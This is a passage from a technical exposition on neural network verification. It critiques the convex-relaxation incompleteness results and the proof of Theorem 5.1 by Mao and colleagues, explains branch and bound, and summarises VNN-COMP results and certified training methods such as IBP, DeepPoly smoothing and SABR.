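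Lemma 4.1 shows that any shorter span also fails if the network is made deeper. The proof inserts identity layers, which pass on their inputs unchanged, between the two parts of the example. The network still computes the same function but now contains many copies of u in a row. If the row is longer than a window, no window contains variables from both before and after the copies, so every constraint concerns either how the network produces u or what it does with u. The relaxation permits a convex set of values for u, so this set again contains (1, 1), and the argument continues as for P₁.

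The span may even grow with the depth. Fix a fraction α below 1 and let the relaxation cover α times the number of layers, rounded down. For the example, the formula in the proof gives the following depths:

| Fraction α | Layers in the padded network | Layers the relaxation spans | Identity layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 55 |

By Theorem 4.2, for every α below 1, every input polytope and every T, some network has an error of at least T. The same padding extends the result on relative error.

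These padded networks are artificial, and a certifier that first deleted the identity layers would recover the five-layer network, where P₃ is exact. The theorem is about relaxations applied to the network as given. It shows that no fixed fraction of the depth is enough in the worst case, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks behave like the padded ones.

### The relaxation comes first

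In both theorems, one chooses the relaxation first and then a network for which its bounds are inexact. No single network makes all the relaxations inexact, because for any network with L layers, P_L is the convex hull of the whole network's input-output graph and therefore gives exact bounds.

The paper's name for the result, a "universal convex barrier", slightly obscures this order. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues state that convex relaxations cannot be complete verifiers even with arbitrary computational resources. Since P_L is itself a convex relaxation, this is true only if one fixes the relaxation's reach before seeing the network. The informal theorem on the same poster includes this condition by referring to relaxations with finite resources.

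The order matters for GCP-CROWN, whose cuts can involve neurons in any layers. Mao and colleagues describe it as a looser version of P_L, so their theorems don't rule out that, for any given network, some set of cuts could make it exact. Finding those cuts may be as hard as exact verification.

The poster also concludes that the result is a reason not to give up more efficiency for precision than current methods do. That doesn't follow from a worst-case theorem. PRIMA verified many more images than the triangle relaxation on normally trained networks, and the theorem doesn't show how many more P₁ could verify.

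### Other activations

The lemmas don't depend on ReLU, so the same strategy works for other activations if networks using them can produce a suitable first and second part. The appendix shows that this is possible for every non-polynomial activation, because networks with such an activation can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set.

The first step is to approximate the first part of a ReLU example closely enough that the approximation's outputs still form a nonconvex set. If each output moves by at most ε, the convex hull also moves by at most ε. A gap of size Δ between the outputs and their hull therefore shrinks by at most 2ε, so choosing ε = Δ/4 leaves a gap of at least Δ/2.

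Next, choose a point c in the hull that is not an output, and let δ be its distance from the nearest output. The second part approximates 2T/δ times the distance to c, with an error of at most T/2. Its true minimum is then at least 2T − T/2, but the lower bound from P₁ is at most T/2, so the bound is too low by at least T.

For relaxations that span several layers, the padding must also be approximate, because other activations may be unable to compute the identity exactly. The proof keeps the error of the k-th padding layer to at most ε/(2k²), so the total stays below ε however many layers it adds.

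The restriction to non-polynomial activations comes from this method of proof, and P₁ is also inexact when the activation is the square. A network with this activation can compute u = (x, x²) and then u₂ − u₁², which is always 0. The inputs −1 and 1 give u = (−1, 1) and u = (1, 1), whose midpoint (0, 1) would give an output of 1.

### Rewriting the network

The ICLR paper also proves a positive result, Theorem 5.1. For every ReLU network f and input polytope X, another ReLU network g agrees with f on X and has exact P₁ bounds there. Corollary 5.2 extends this to every continuous piecewise linear function, because a ReLU network can compute any such function. In the abstract, Mao and colleagues say that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this. They present it as one of two ways to make joint relaxations complete; the other is to partition the input region.

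Theorem 5.1 is true, and can be proved by clipping the output of f to its true minimum and maximum on X. The proof in Appendix G.1 instead keeps all of f and adds neurons that copy the network's inputs into every hidden layer. This takes one ReLU per input and layer, because ReLU(t − m) + m = t when m is a lower bound on the input t. The last layer ignores the copies. According to the proof, P₁ computes the convex hull of the network's true outputs because the last hidden layer contains x.

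That step fails on the paper's own example. With the copies, the first hidden layer holds both u and x. The inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give

- x = (−1, 1) and u = (0, 2)
- x = (−1, −1) and u = (2, 0)

P₁ must allow the midpoint, x = (−1, 0) and u = (1, 1), because the hull is convex. The true value of u at x = (−1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so the copy of x is enough to show that the midpoint is impossible, but no constraint excludes it. The next layers compute y from u alone and get 0, as before.

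Lemma 3.2 applies to every network, including the one with copies, so it gives the same conclusion without any calculation. The first part of the network with copies outputs (u, x), the hull of these outputs contains the midpoint above, and the second part outputs 0 at that point.

Copying inputs does not change the bounds of P₁ on any network. Suppose P₁ permits the same values for a layer's original neurons with and without the copies. The next layer's original neurons depend only on these values, so the set of their true outputs is the same in both cases, and so is its convex hull. By induction, the same holds for every later layer, including the output. A copy of x would help only if the relaxation could use it with the true function from x to u, but P₁ has already replaced the layers that compute this function with their hull.

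The clip works because it changes the later layers' output at points that the first layer never produces. In the example, the network 1 + ReLU(y − 1) still outputs y for every real input, but at u = (1, 1) it outputs 1 instead of 0. By Lemma 3.2, any successful rewriting that leaves the first ReLU layer unchanged must keep the output of the remaining layers within the true range on the entire hull, not only on the values that the first layer produces.

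However, writing down the clip requires knowing the true minimum, which is what the certifier was supposed to find. The clip therefore proves the existence statement but is of no use for verifying a given network. The abstract says that a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons makes joint relaxations complete, which suggests a recipe that one could carry out without knowing the answer. The input copies would have been such a recipe. Complexity theory doesn't rule out another one, because P₁ is itself hard to compute and the difficulty of verification could lie in computing it, but the printed proof doesn't give one.

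### One region or every box

Theorem 5.1 also fixes the region X before the network is chosen, so its requirement is weaker than exactness on every box, and even IBP can satisfy it by clipping.

Even with P₁, a clip made for one region can be loose on a smaller one. Adding a third input x₃ in [0, 1] to the example's output gives y + x₃, whose true minimum is 1. Clipping this sum from below at 1 makes the P₁ lower bound exact. If x₃ is then restricted to [0.5, 1], the true minimum rises to 1.5, but P₁ gives a lower bound of 0.5 without the clip and 1 with it.

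A better rewriting clips y before adding x₃, which gives 1 + ReLU(y − 1) + x₃. This network has exact P₁ bounds on every box inside the domain. If a smaller box contains inputs with y = 1, the clip makes the lower bound exact. If it contains none, u stays either in the part of the triangle where u₁ + u₂ < 1 or on one of the segments. Since y is linear on each of these sets, taking the hull does not change the minimum. The upper bound needs no clip because y is a convex function of u, and a convex function has the same maximum on a set and on its hull. Theorem 5.1 does not settle whether every piecewise linear function has such a rewriting.

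| Requirement | IBP and triangle | P₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Every piecewise linear function has a network that is exact on one region chosen in advance | Yes, by clipping | Yes, by clipping |
| The maximum of two or more inputs has one network that is exact on every box | No | Yes |
| Every piecewise linear function has one network that is exact on every box | No | Open |

Joint relaxations have a provable advantage over single-neuron ones, but this follows from the second row, not Theorem 5.1. The nested network for the maximum of several inputs is exact on the unit cube. It is also exact on every smaller box, because each new input still varies independently of the maximum of the earlier ones.

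P₁ is also exact on every box for any function that one hidden layer can compute, but one hidden layer can't compute every piecewise linear function. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each kink runs along a complete line. The kinks of max(0, x, y) are three rays that start at the origin, so this function needs a second hidden layer. P₁ can handle this function by nesting, but there is no general method for deeper networks.

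### Semidefinite relaxations

The theorems of Mao and colleagues don't directly cover semidefinite relaxations. Their P₁ and Pᵣ process the network in windows of adjacent layers, whereas the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues uses one matrix for the products of variables from all layers. The argument that identity layers block information therefore doesn't apply to it without changes.

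A direct calculation shows that the semidefinite relaxation nevertheless fails on the same example. Its constraints only have to hold on average over a collection of points. Take the two inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with equal weight, give u its true values (0, 2) and (2, 0), and set all four ReLU outputs of the second hidden layer to 0 at both points. The average of u is (1, 1), so the inputs of those four ReLUs, which are u₁ − 1, 1 − u₁, u₂ − 1 and 1 − u₂, all average 0. The conditions on each ReLU with input v and output z then hold:

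- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v hold on average, since both sides are 0.
- z(z − v) = 0 holds because z is 0 at both points.

The interval conditions also hold. For example, the condition for u₁ is u₁² ≤ 2u₁, which the values 0 and 2 both satisfy. The relaxation therefore allows an output of 0, the same bound that P₁ gives, although the true minimum is 1.

Stronger semidefinite relaxations add products of several variables to the matrix. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that one such relaxation is exact for networks with one ReLU layer if each undecided ReLU shares inputs with at most one other and the pairs that share inputs meet a further regularity condition. A relaxation of moderate size is likely to need some restriction of this sort to be exact, because verifying even networks with one hidden layer is coNP-hard.

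Hardness results limit only polynomial-time certifiers, and only if P ≠ NP. The theorems of Mao and colleagues hold without that assumption, and they apply to P₁ even though computing it may take exponential time.

*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) describes semidefinite relaxations as tighter than linear programming but increasingly loose as networks get deeper. This is consistent with the example, where P₁ works with one hidden layer but fails with two, although the mechanism in trained networks may be different.

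There seems to be no published follow-up yet that extends the incompleteness theorems or repairs the proof of Theorem 5.1. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes joint constraints as bypassing the convex barrier. This is correct for the single-neuron barrier, but the resulting bounds need not be exact.

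## Splitting the problem into cases

Any relaxation that handles a fixed number of layers at a time is inexact on some network. This includes P₁, the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. A verifier can still get exact answers by splitting the problem into smaller cases, on which the relaxation is tighter. According to Mao and colleagues, this method, called branch and bound, is currently the most effective method for complete verification.

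### Bound, stop or split

Suppose the task is to prove that a network's output never exceeds some threshold on an input box. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole box, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on the output with the relaxation.
2. If the bound is at or below the threshold, the property holds on this case, so drop it.
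3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If an output exceeds the threshold, the property is false and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, split the case into two that together cover it, and add both to the list.

A split either divides the range of one network input or fixes the sign of an unstable neuron's input. If no unresolved cases remain, the property is true.

The network y + ReLU(x − y) never exceeds 1.2 on the unit square, but IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation all fail to prove it in one step. With the triangle relaxation and three input splits, the proof succeeds:

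| Case | Triangle upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| x in [0, 1], y in [0, 1] | 1.5 | Halve the range of x |
| x in [0, 0.5], y in [0, 1] | 1.167 | Done |
| x in [0.5, 1], y in [0, 1] | 1.333 | Halve the range of y |
| x in [0.5, 1], y in [0, 0.5] | 1 | Done |
| x in [0.5, 1], y in [0.5, 1] | 1.25 | Halve the range of x |
| x in [0.5, 0.75], y in [0.5, 1] | 1.083 | Done |
| x in [0.75, 1], y in [0.5, 1] | 1.167 | Done |

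### Splitting the input box

Splitting the input brings the bound arbitrarily close to the true maximum, but in this example the bound never reaches it. Dividing the square into a k by k grid of equal cells makes the neuron stable on every cell off the diagonal, so the triangle relaxation is exact there. On a diagonal cell [t, t + s]² with s = 1/k, its upper bound is t + 3s/2. The largest of these bounds comes from the top right cell and equals 1 + 1/(2k).

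Uneven cuts don't help, because any finite partition into boxes includes a box of the form [p, 1] × [q, 1] with p and q below 1. At x = y = 1, where y already contributes 1, the triangle still allows a positive ReLU output of (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2 − p − q). Mao and colleagues give the corresponding argument for IBP. On the same box, IBP bounds y by 1 and x − y by 1 − q, so its upper bound is 2 − q, which stays above 1 for any finite number of boxes.

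When checking robustness, input splitting can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly 0. If the margin is positive on a whole box, its minimum there is also positive. All three relaxations become arbitrarily tight as boxes shrink, so finitely many boxes are enough to prove that the margin is positive. If the margin is negative somewhere, testing one point in each remaining box eventually finds a bad input.

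Branch and bound also needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it splits only where the bound is too loose. To prove that the output is at most 1.001, a uniform grid needs 500 × 500 = 250,000 cells. If the verifier instead cuts the square into quarters, only the quarter that contains (1, 1) has a bound above 1, so it splits only that quarter again. The same happens in each round, and after nine rounds the verifier has 28 boxes and a bound just below 1.001.

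With many inputs, however, halving every range even once is out of the question. For an MNIST image it would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Splitting once on the sign of x − y gives exact bounds for the whole square. If x ≥ y, the ReLU returns its input and the output is y + (x − y) = x. If x ≤ y, the ReLU returns 0 and the output is y. In both cases, the output has the range [0, 1].

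The case x ≥ y is a triangle, not a box, so the verifier needs a way to use the extra inequality. A linear programming solver can simply take it as another constraint. β-CROWN instead adds it to the objective with a multiplier. Consider the network

2x − y − ReLU(x − y),

which computes 2x − max(x, y) and never exceeds 1 on the unit square. In the case x ≤ y it equals 2x − y. Over the whole square, that expression can reach 2, at x = 1 and y = 0, but this point is not in the case. Since y − x is never negative in the case, adding β(y − x) with β ≥ 0 can only raise the output there, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the output. The maximum of the sum over the square is 2 − β for β between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 it is exactly 1.

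The split doesn't help IBP in the first example. When x ≥ y, IBP bounds both the ReLU's output and y by 1, so its bound on their sum is still 2.

With n unstable neurons, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Once a case fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is affine on that case and a linear program gives exact bounds. Branch and bound on neuron signs therefore always finishes, given enough time, even when the smallest margin is 0.

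The type of split a verifier uses depends on the problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the developers' descriptions of 13 tools. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA splits both at the same time.

### When P₁ is exact on every case

Splitting also makes P₁ complete. P₁ loses precision when it replaces a non-convex set of values with its convex hull, so it loses none on a case where the sets are already convex. Proposition 5.3 of Mao and colleagues shows that the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound P₁ finds over the cases are exact if two conditions hold. Each case, and the set of values it produces after every later affine layer, must be a convex polytope, and the cases together must produce all of the network's outputs.

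For y + ReLU(x − y), the whole unit square satisfies the condition because the pairs (ReLU(x − y), y) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is convex. P₁ therefore needs no split.

The two-hidden-layer network on which P₁ failed does need splits. Its first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(v₁) and u₂ = ReLU(v₂), the rest computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, and P₁ gave a lower bound of 0 instead of 1. The possible values of u formed a triangle with two segments attached. Three cases separate these parts:

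- If v₂ ≤ 0, u lies on the horizontal axis.
- If v₂ ≥ 0 and v₁ ≤ 0, u lies on the vertical axis.
- If both are at least 0, u lies in the triangle.

Each of these sets is convex, and P₁ returns the exact minimum, 1, in all three cases.

Mao and colleagues describe the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only in the sense that, for any non-convex set of values, some choice of later layers makes P₁ inexact. A particular network can violate the condition and still have exact bounds. For example, the network ReLU(ReLU(x)) + ReLU(ReLU(−x)) computes |x| with a redundant second layer. On [−1, 1], the outputs of its first layer form a non-convex L shape. P₁ replaces this shape with the triangle around it, but the sum of the two coordinates ranges over [0, 1] on both, so the bounds are exact.

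The paper's appendix outlines an algorithm that finds suitable cases. It follows each piece of the input region through the network and divides the piece whenever its image stops being convex. Mao and colleagues note that dividing and merging the pieces may take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical version to future work.

### How many cases are necessary

To compare relaxations inside branch and bound, Mao and colleagues define partition complexity as the maximum number of subproblems a method must solve to compute exact bounds for a given network and input region. They compare it with the number of activation patterns, where an activation pattern records which of the network's ReLUs are active at an input. For example, y + ReLU(x − y) has two activation patterns on the unit square, one for each side of the diagonal.

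Proposition 5.6 states that, for every ReLU network and every input region,

cases with a multi-neuron relaxation ≤ activation patterns ≤ cases with a single-neuron relaxation.

The first inequality holds because one can always use one case per activation pattern. In each case the network is affine, and a multi-neuron relaxation is at least as tight as a single-neuron one.

A single-neuron method does not always have to go through every pattern, so the second inequality is false if taken literally. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] has one pattern for negative inputs, one for positive inputs and a third at 0, but the triangle relaxation gives its exact range, [0, 1], without any split. The same is true for every convex function of one variable that can be encoded with one ReLU per kink and positive weights. With ten kinks, such an encoding has at least eleven patterns but still needs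 only one case.

This also happens in networks with more than one hidden layer. The network |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from above has six patterns, not counting those that occur only on boundaries, because u₁ or u₂ can be above or below 1 on the axes. But the triangle relaxation is exact on the same three cases as P₁. The verifier solves five subproblems, including the larger cases it had to split first.

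The triangle relaxation is exact when every neuron is stable, but it can also be exact when some are unstable. The proof treats only the first condition as a guarantee of exactness, so the proposition holds if partition complexity means the number of final cases for a verifier that keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. Actual verifiers can stop earlier. A verifier can recognise that the bounds for |x| are exact by running the network at 0 and 1, where the output equals the lower and upper bounds. When it only has to prove a property, it can stop as soon as the bound is good enough to prove it.

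The inequalities allow equality, so they don't prove that multi-neuron relaxations ever need fewer cases. To show that they can, Mao and colleagues use the maximum of d inputs on the unit cube, computed by comparing the largest input so far with the next one. The d − 1 comparisons give 2ᵈ⁻¹ patterns. P₁ needs only one case, and its number of constraints grows linearly with d. The paper argues that branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs all 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases.

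That number depends on the order of the splits. If the verifier starts with the first comparison, each split leaves two problems with one fewer input, so the number of cases doubles every time. If it starts with the last comparison, one of the two cases is that the last input is larger than all the others. The output then equals that input, so its range is known exactly. The earlier neurons may still be unstable, but they no longer affect the output. Only the other case needs another split, on the preceding comparison. This order gives d final cases, so 10 inputs need 10 cases instead of 512. P₁ keeps an advantage, but in this example a good choice of neurons to split reduces it from exponential to linear.

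### Tighter bounds or more cases

The total time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases but usually increases the time per case, so it saves time only if the number of cases falls by a larger factor than the time per case rises. Partition complexity ignores the time per case, so it counts a case solved with P₁, which is coNP-hard to compute, the same as one solved with DeepPoly.

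α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounds of α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, keeps each case cheap and processes cases in parallel on a GPU. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds of hidden neurons. Figures for two sets of problems show both outcomes of the trade-off. The first set, nn4sys, contains networks for databases and video streaming, and the second, lsnc, concerns the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. The benchmark website Wizwand lists them in *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* and *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*:

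| Problems | Method | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | α,β-CROWN | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | with relaxed clipping | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| nn4sys | with complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |
| lsnc | α,β-CROWN | 142 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | with relaxed clipping | 92 million | 99 s |
| lsnc | with complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

All three methods proved the same number of properties within each set. On nn4sys, complete clipping halves the number of cases but makes each one take almost four times as long. On lsnc, it reduces the number of cases by a factor of 27 but makes each one take about 20 times as long.

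Mao and colleagues suggest using efficient multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound, and write that all existing methods bound their cases with single-neuron relaxations. This overlooks α,β-CROWN, which tightens its bounds with GCP-CROWN's cutting planes that link several neurons. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to an integer programming solver, with tight starting intervals from α-CROWN.

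NeuralSAT, another complete verifier, adapts conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of signs is impossible, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### Results from the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 instances with a total time limit of 132 hours, or about 140 seconds each on average.

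α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in 2025. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several relaxations, including optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN, with branch and bound on a GPU. In the report on the previous year's competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) had already observed that the best tools were converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound.

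In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances (95%) in the regular track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. On the nine benchmarks of the extended track, which fewer teams had voted for, α,β-CROWN solved 81%. The following table shows how much its results varied. The time limits are averages from the 2026 edition of the same benchmarks.

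| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 s |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 1,200 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 100 s |
| CORA, image classification | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 30 s |
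| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 100 s |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 100 s |

The overall figure of 95% is high in large part because 40% of the regular track's instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. All 124 unsolved instances in the track involve image classifiers. An instance also counts as solved when a verifier finds a counterexample rather than proves robustness, as happened in 131 of the 153 solved instances in the CORA benchmark.

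A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but in some of its instances only a single pixel can change, which probably leaves few neurons unstable. The transformers contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU. Their benchmark also excludes images that a strong attack can break or that a simple CROWN-like method can certify, so only harder ones remain.

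One benchmark uses networks to encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Many hardness proofs rely on this type of problem. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances, while PyRAT found every counterexample but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. Random formulas are often much easier than the worst case, so solving all 100 instances doesn't conflict with the hardness proofs.

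The 2026 competition also included two tools built on simple methods. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It finished ninth of 13, ahead of several tools that do split, although some of those entered fewer benchmarks. Agate, which splits input boxes and bounds them with IBP, finished last. Ladner and colleagues report that its developer attributes this partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

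Some answers in the competition are not proofs. In 2025 the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN, but one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed counterexamples a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 19 of NNV's 190 answers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers with or without the tolerance.

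## What the limits mean for training certifiable networks

Training can change a network's weights until even a certifier that uses little compute gives tight bounds, whereas a verifier must work with fixed weights. The approximation theorems guarantee that networks with nearly exact IBP bounds exist, but give no practical way to find them. Certified training searches for them by gradient descent. It produces networks that a verifier can prove robust on many images, but these networks classify unperturbed images much less accurately than networks trained without certification.

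### Training against a bound

Ordinary training of a classifier lowers the cross-entropy loss. If mᵢ is the margin of the correct class over wrong class i, the loss for one image is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

which is small when all margins are large. Robust training tries to lower the highest value that this loss takes anywhere in the box around the image. Computing that value is as hard as exact verification, so training methods replace it with something easier.

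Adversarial training attacks the network, usually with PGD, and lowers the loss at the point the attack finds. This loss is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training instead computes the loss from a certifier's lower bounds on the margins, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Suppose there are two classes and the smallest margin on the box is 0.3, which gives a true worst-case loss of 0.55. If an attack finds a point with margin 0.5 and the certifier's lower bound on the margin is −0.2, adversarial training uses a loss of 0.47 and certified training uses a loss of 0.80.

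IBP bounds can be extremely wide at the start of training. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and increased it to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data. Later methods use better initial weights and need a shorter schedule.

### The loosest relaxation often trains the best networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether a tighter relaxation helps training, as one would expect because its loss is closer to the true worst case. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with each of five relaxations, then certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they took a network with ordinary training, plotted the share of images each relaxation certified at each radius, and computed the area under each curve.

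| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| DeepPoly (CROWN) | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

hBox represents affine layers exactly but bounds each unstable ReLU by an interval. CROWN-IBP (R) takes the intervals for the hidden neurons from IBP and uses CROWN only for the output.

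The comparison between IBP and hBox is the most informative, because hBox is at least as tight as IBP on every network. Certifying the IBP-trained network with hBox would therefore give an accuracy of at least 86.8%. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so it failed to find a better network that is known to exist. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a relaxation that is always tighter than another can never do worse. The argument doesn't extend to DeepPoly, which is looser than IBP on some networks.

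In one exception to this pattern, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4% on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. But none of the tighter relaxations beat IBP consistently across the four datasets in the study.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights, the first of which is continuity. For example, the network 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w in [−1, 1], has a true minimum of 1 for every w, and IBP computes it exactly. DeepPoly also gives 1 when w ≤ 0, but when w is positive its area rule switches the lower line from 0 to x + w, and the bound drops to w.

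At w = 0.1, the DeepPoly bound is 0.1. Moving w to −0.1 would raise the bound to 1, but the slope at 0.1 is positive, so gradient ascent on the bound increases w instead. In a large network, a jump like this in the bound can occur at any unstable ReLU.

The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of a small shift δ in the first layer's weights. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ and DeepPoly, the slope u/(u − l) of each upper line also depends on δ, and every further layer multiplies and adds such fractions. The bound is then a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be very high. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

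These explanations fit the table, though five relaxations are not many for separating three properties. A further experiment varied continuity more directly. The study widened every IBP interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous. It also tested widening the intervals by varying amounts up to ω, which keeps them tighter but makes the loss discontinuous.

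With ω = 1, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%. The version with the fewest jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, but the one with the most jumps reached only 57.0% on average over four runs. So a few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness, but many jumps did much more. Looseness alone also becomes harmful, as the continuous version fell to 45.4% with ω = 3.

Repairing the tighter relaxations proved difficult. If DeepPoly always uses the ReLU's input as its lower line, the jump in the example disappears, but a new one appears where a neuron becomes inactive. Using the same line for inactive neurons removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such changes, but training with the resulting relaxations never produced better networks than training with IBP.

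### Averaging over nearby weights

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smooth the loss without changing the relaxation. They replace the loss at each weight setting with its average over Gaussian noise added to the weights. They prove that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the loss doesn't grow too fast.

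In the example with the single weight w, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope of the DeepPoly bound at w = 0.05 from 1 to about −2.8. Gradient ascent then moves w across the jump to the better side. Too little noise leaves the bad local optima in place, and too much flattens the good ones.

Computing the average exactly would take too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE compares the loss when random noise is added to the weights with the loss when the same noise is subtracted. It doesn't need the gradient of the relaxation, but it used 256 noisy networks per step in their experiments. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the network and is up to 40 times faster.

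The table shows accuracies certified by the complete verifier MN-BaB. CNN3 and CNN5 are small convolutional networks, and the smoothing method is PGPE for CNN3 and RGS for CNN5.

| Network | Data and ε | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| CNN3 | MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CNN3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
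| CNN3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |
| CNN5 | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CNN5 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly does better than IBP at the smaller radii, but IBP with ordinary gradients is still ahead at the larger radii. On CNN5, DeepPoly beats IBP even without smoothing, by almost eight points on CIFAR-10, so the paradox does not always hold.

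The CNN3 results don't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and the others did not. The CNN5 comparison isolates it better, since RGS used the same settings as ordinary training. A wider CNN5 with 1.25 million parameters, trained with smoothed DeepPoly, reached 59.34% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That is more than IBP achieves on CNN7, a 17-million-parameter network that most recent studies use. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with DeepPoly because it takes too long.

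### Small boxes and mixed losses

The most successful methods on CNN7 keep IBP and reduce its influence on the loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe several of them:

- SABR runs IBP on a smaller box inside the full one, placed around a point that an attack has found.
- TAPS splits the network in two, bounds the first part with IBP and attacks the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the overestimate from IBP.
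- MTL-IBP adds α times the IBP loss to 1 − α times the adversarial loss. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins in this way instead of the losses.

For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) from the three-point problem has a true minimum of 0.2 on [−0.8, 0.8], but its IBP bound is −0.6. If an attack finds the minimum at x = 0.8 and SABR then uses the interval [0, 0.8], the second ReLU is always 0 and IBP gives exactly 0.2. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP combines the attack's value of 0.2 with the full-interval IBP bound of −0.6 to get 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12.

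None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantees come from a complete verifier that runs after training. The verifier needs the network to be reasonably easy to bound, so some IBP has to stay in the loss. Melis and colleagues varied the IBP weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. As α decreased, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

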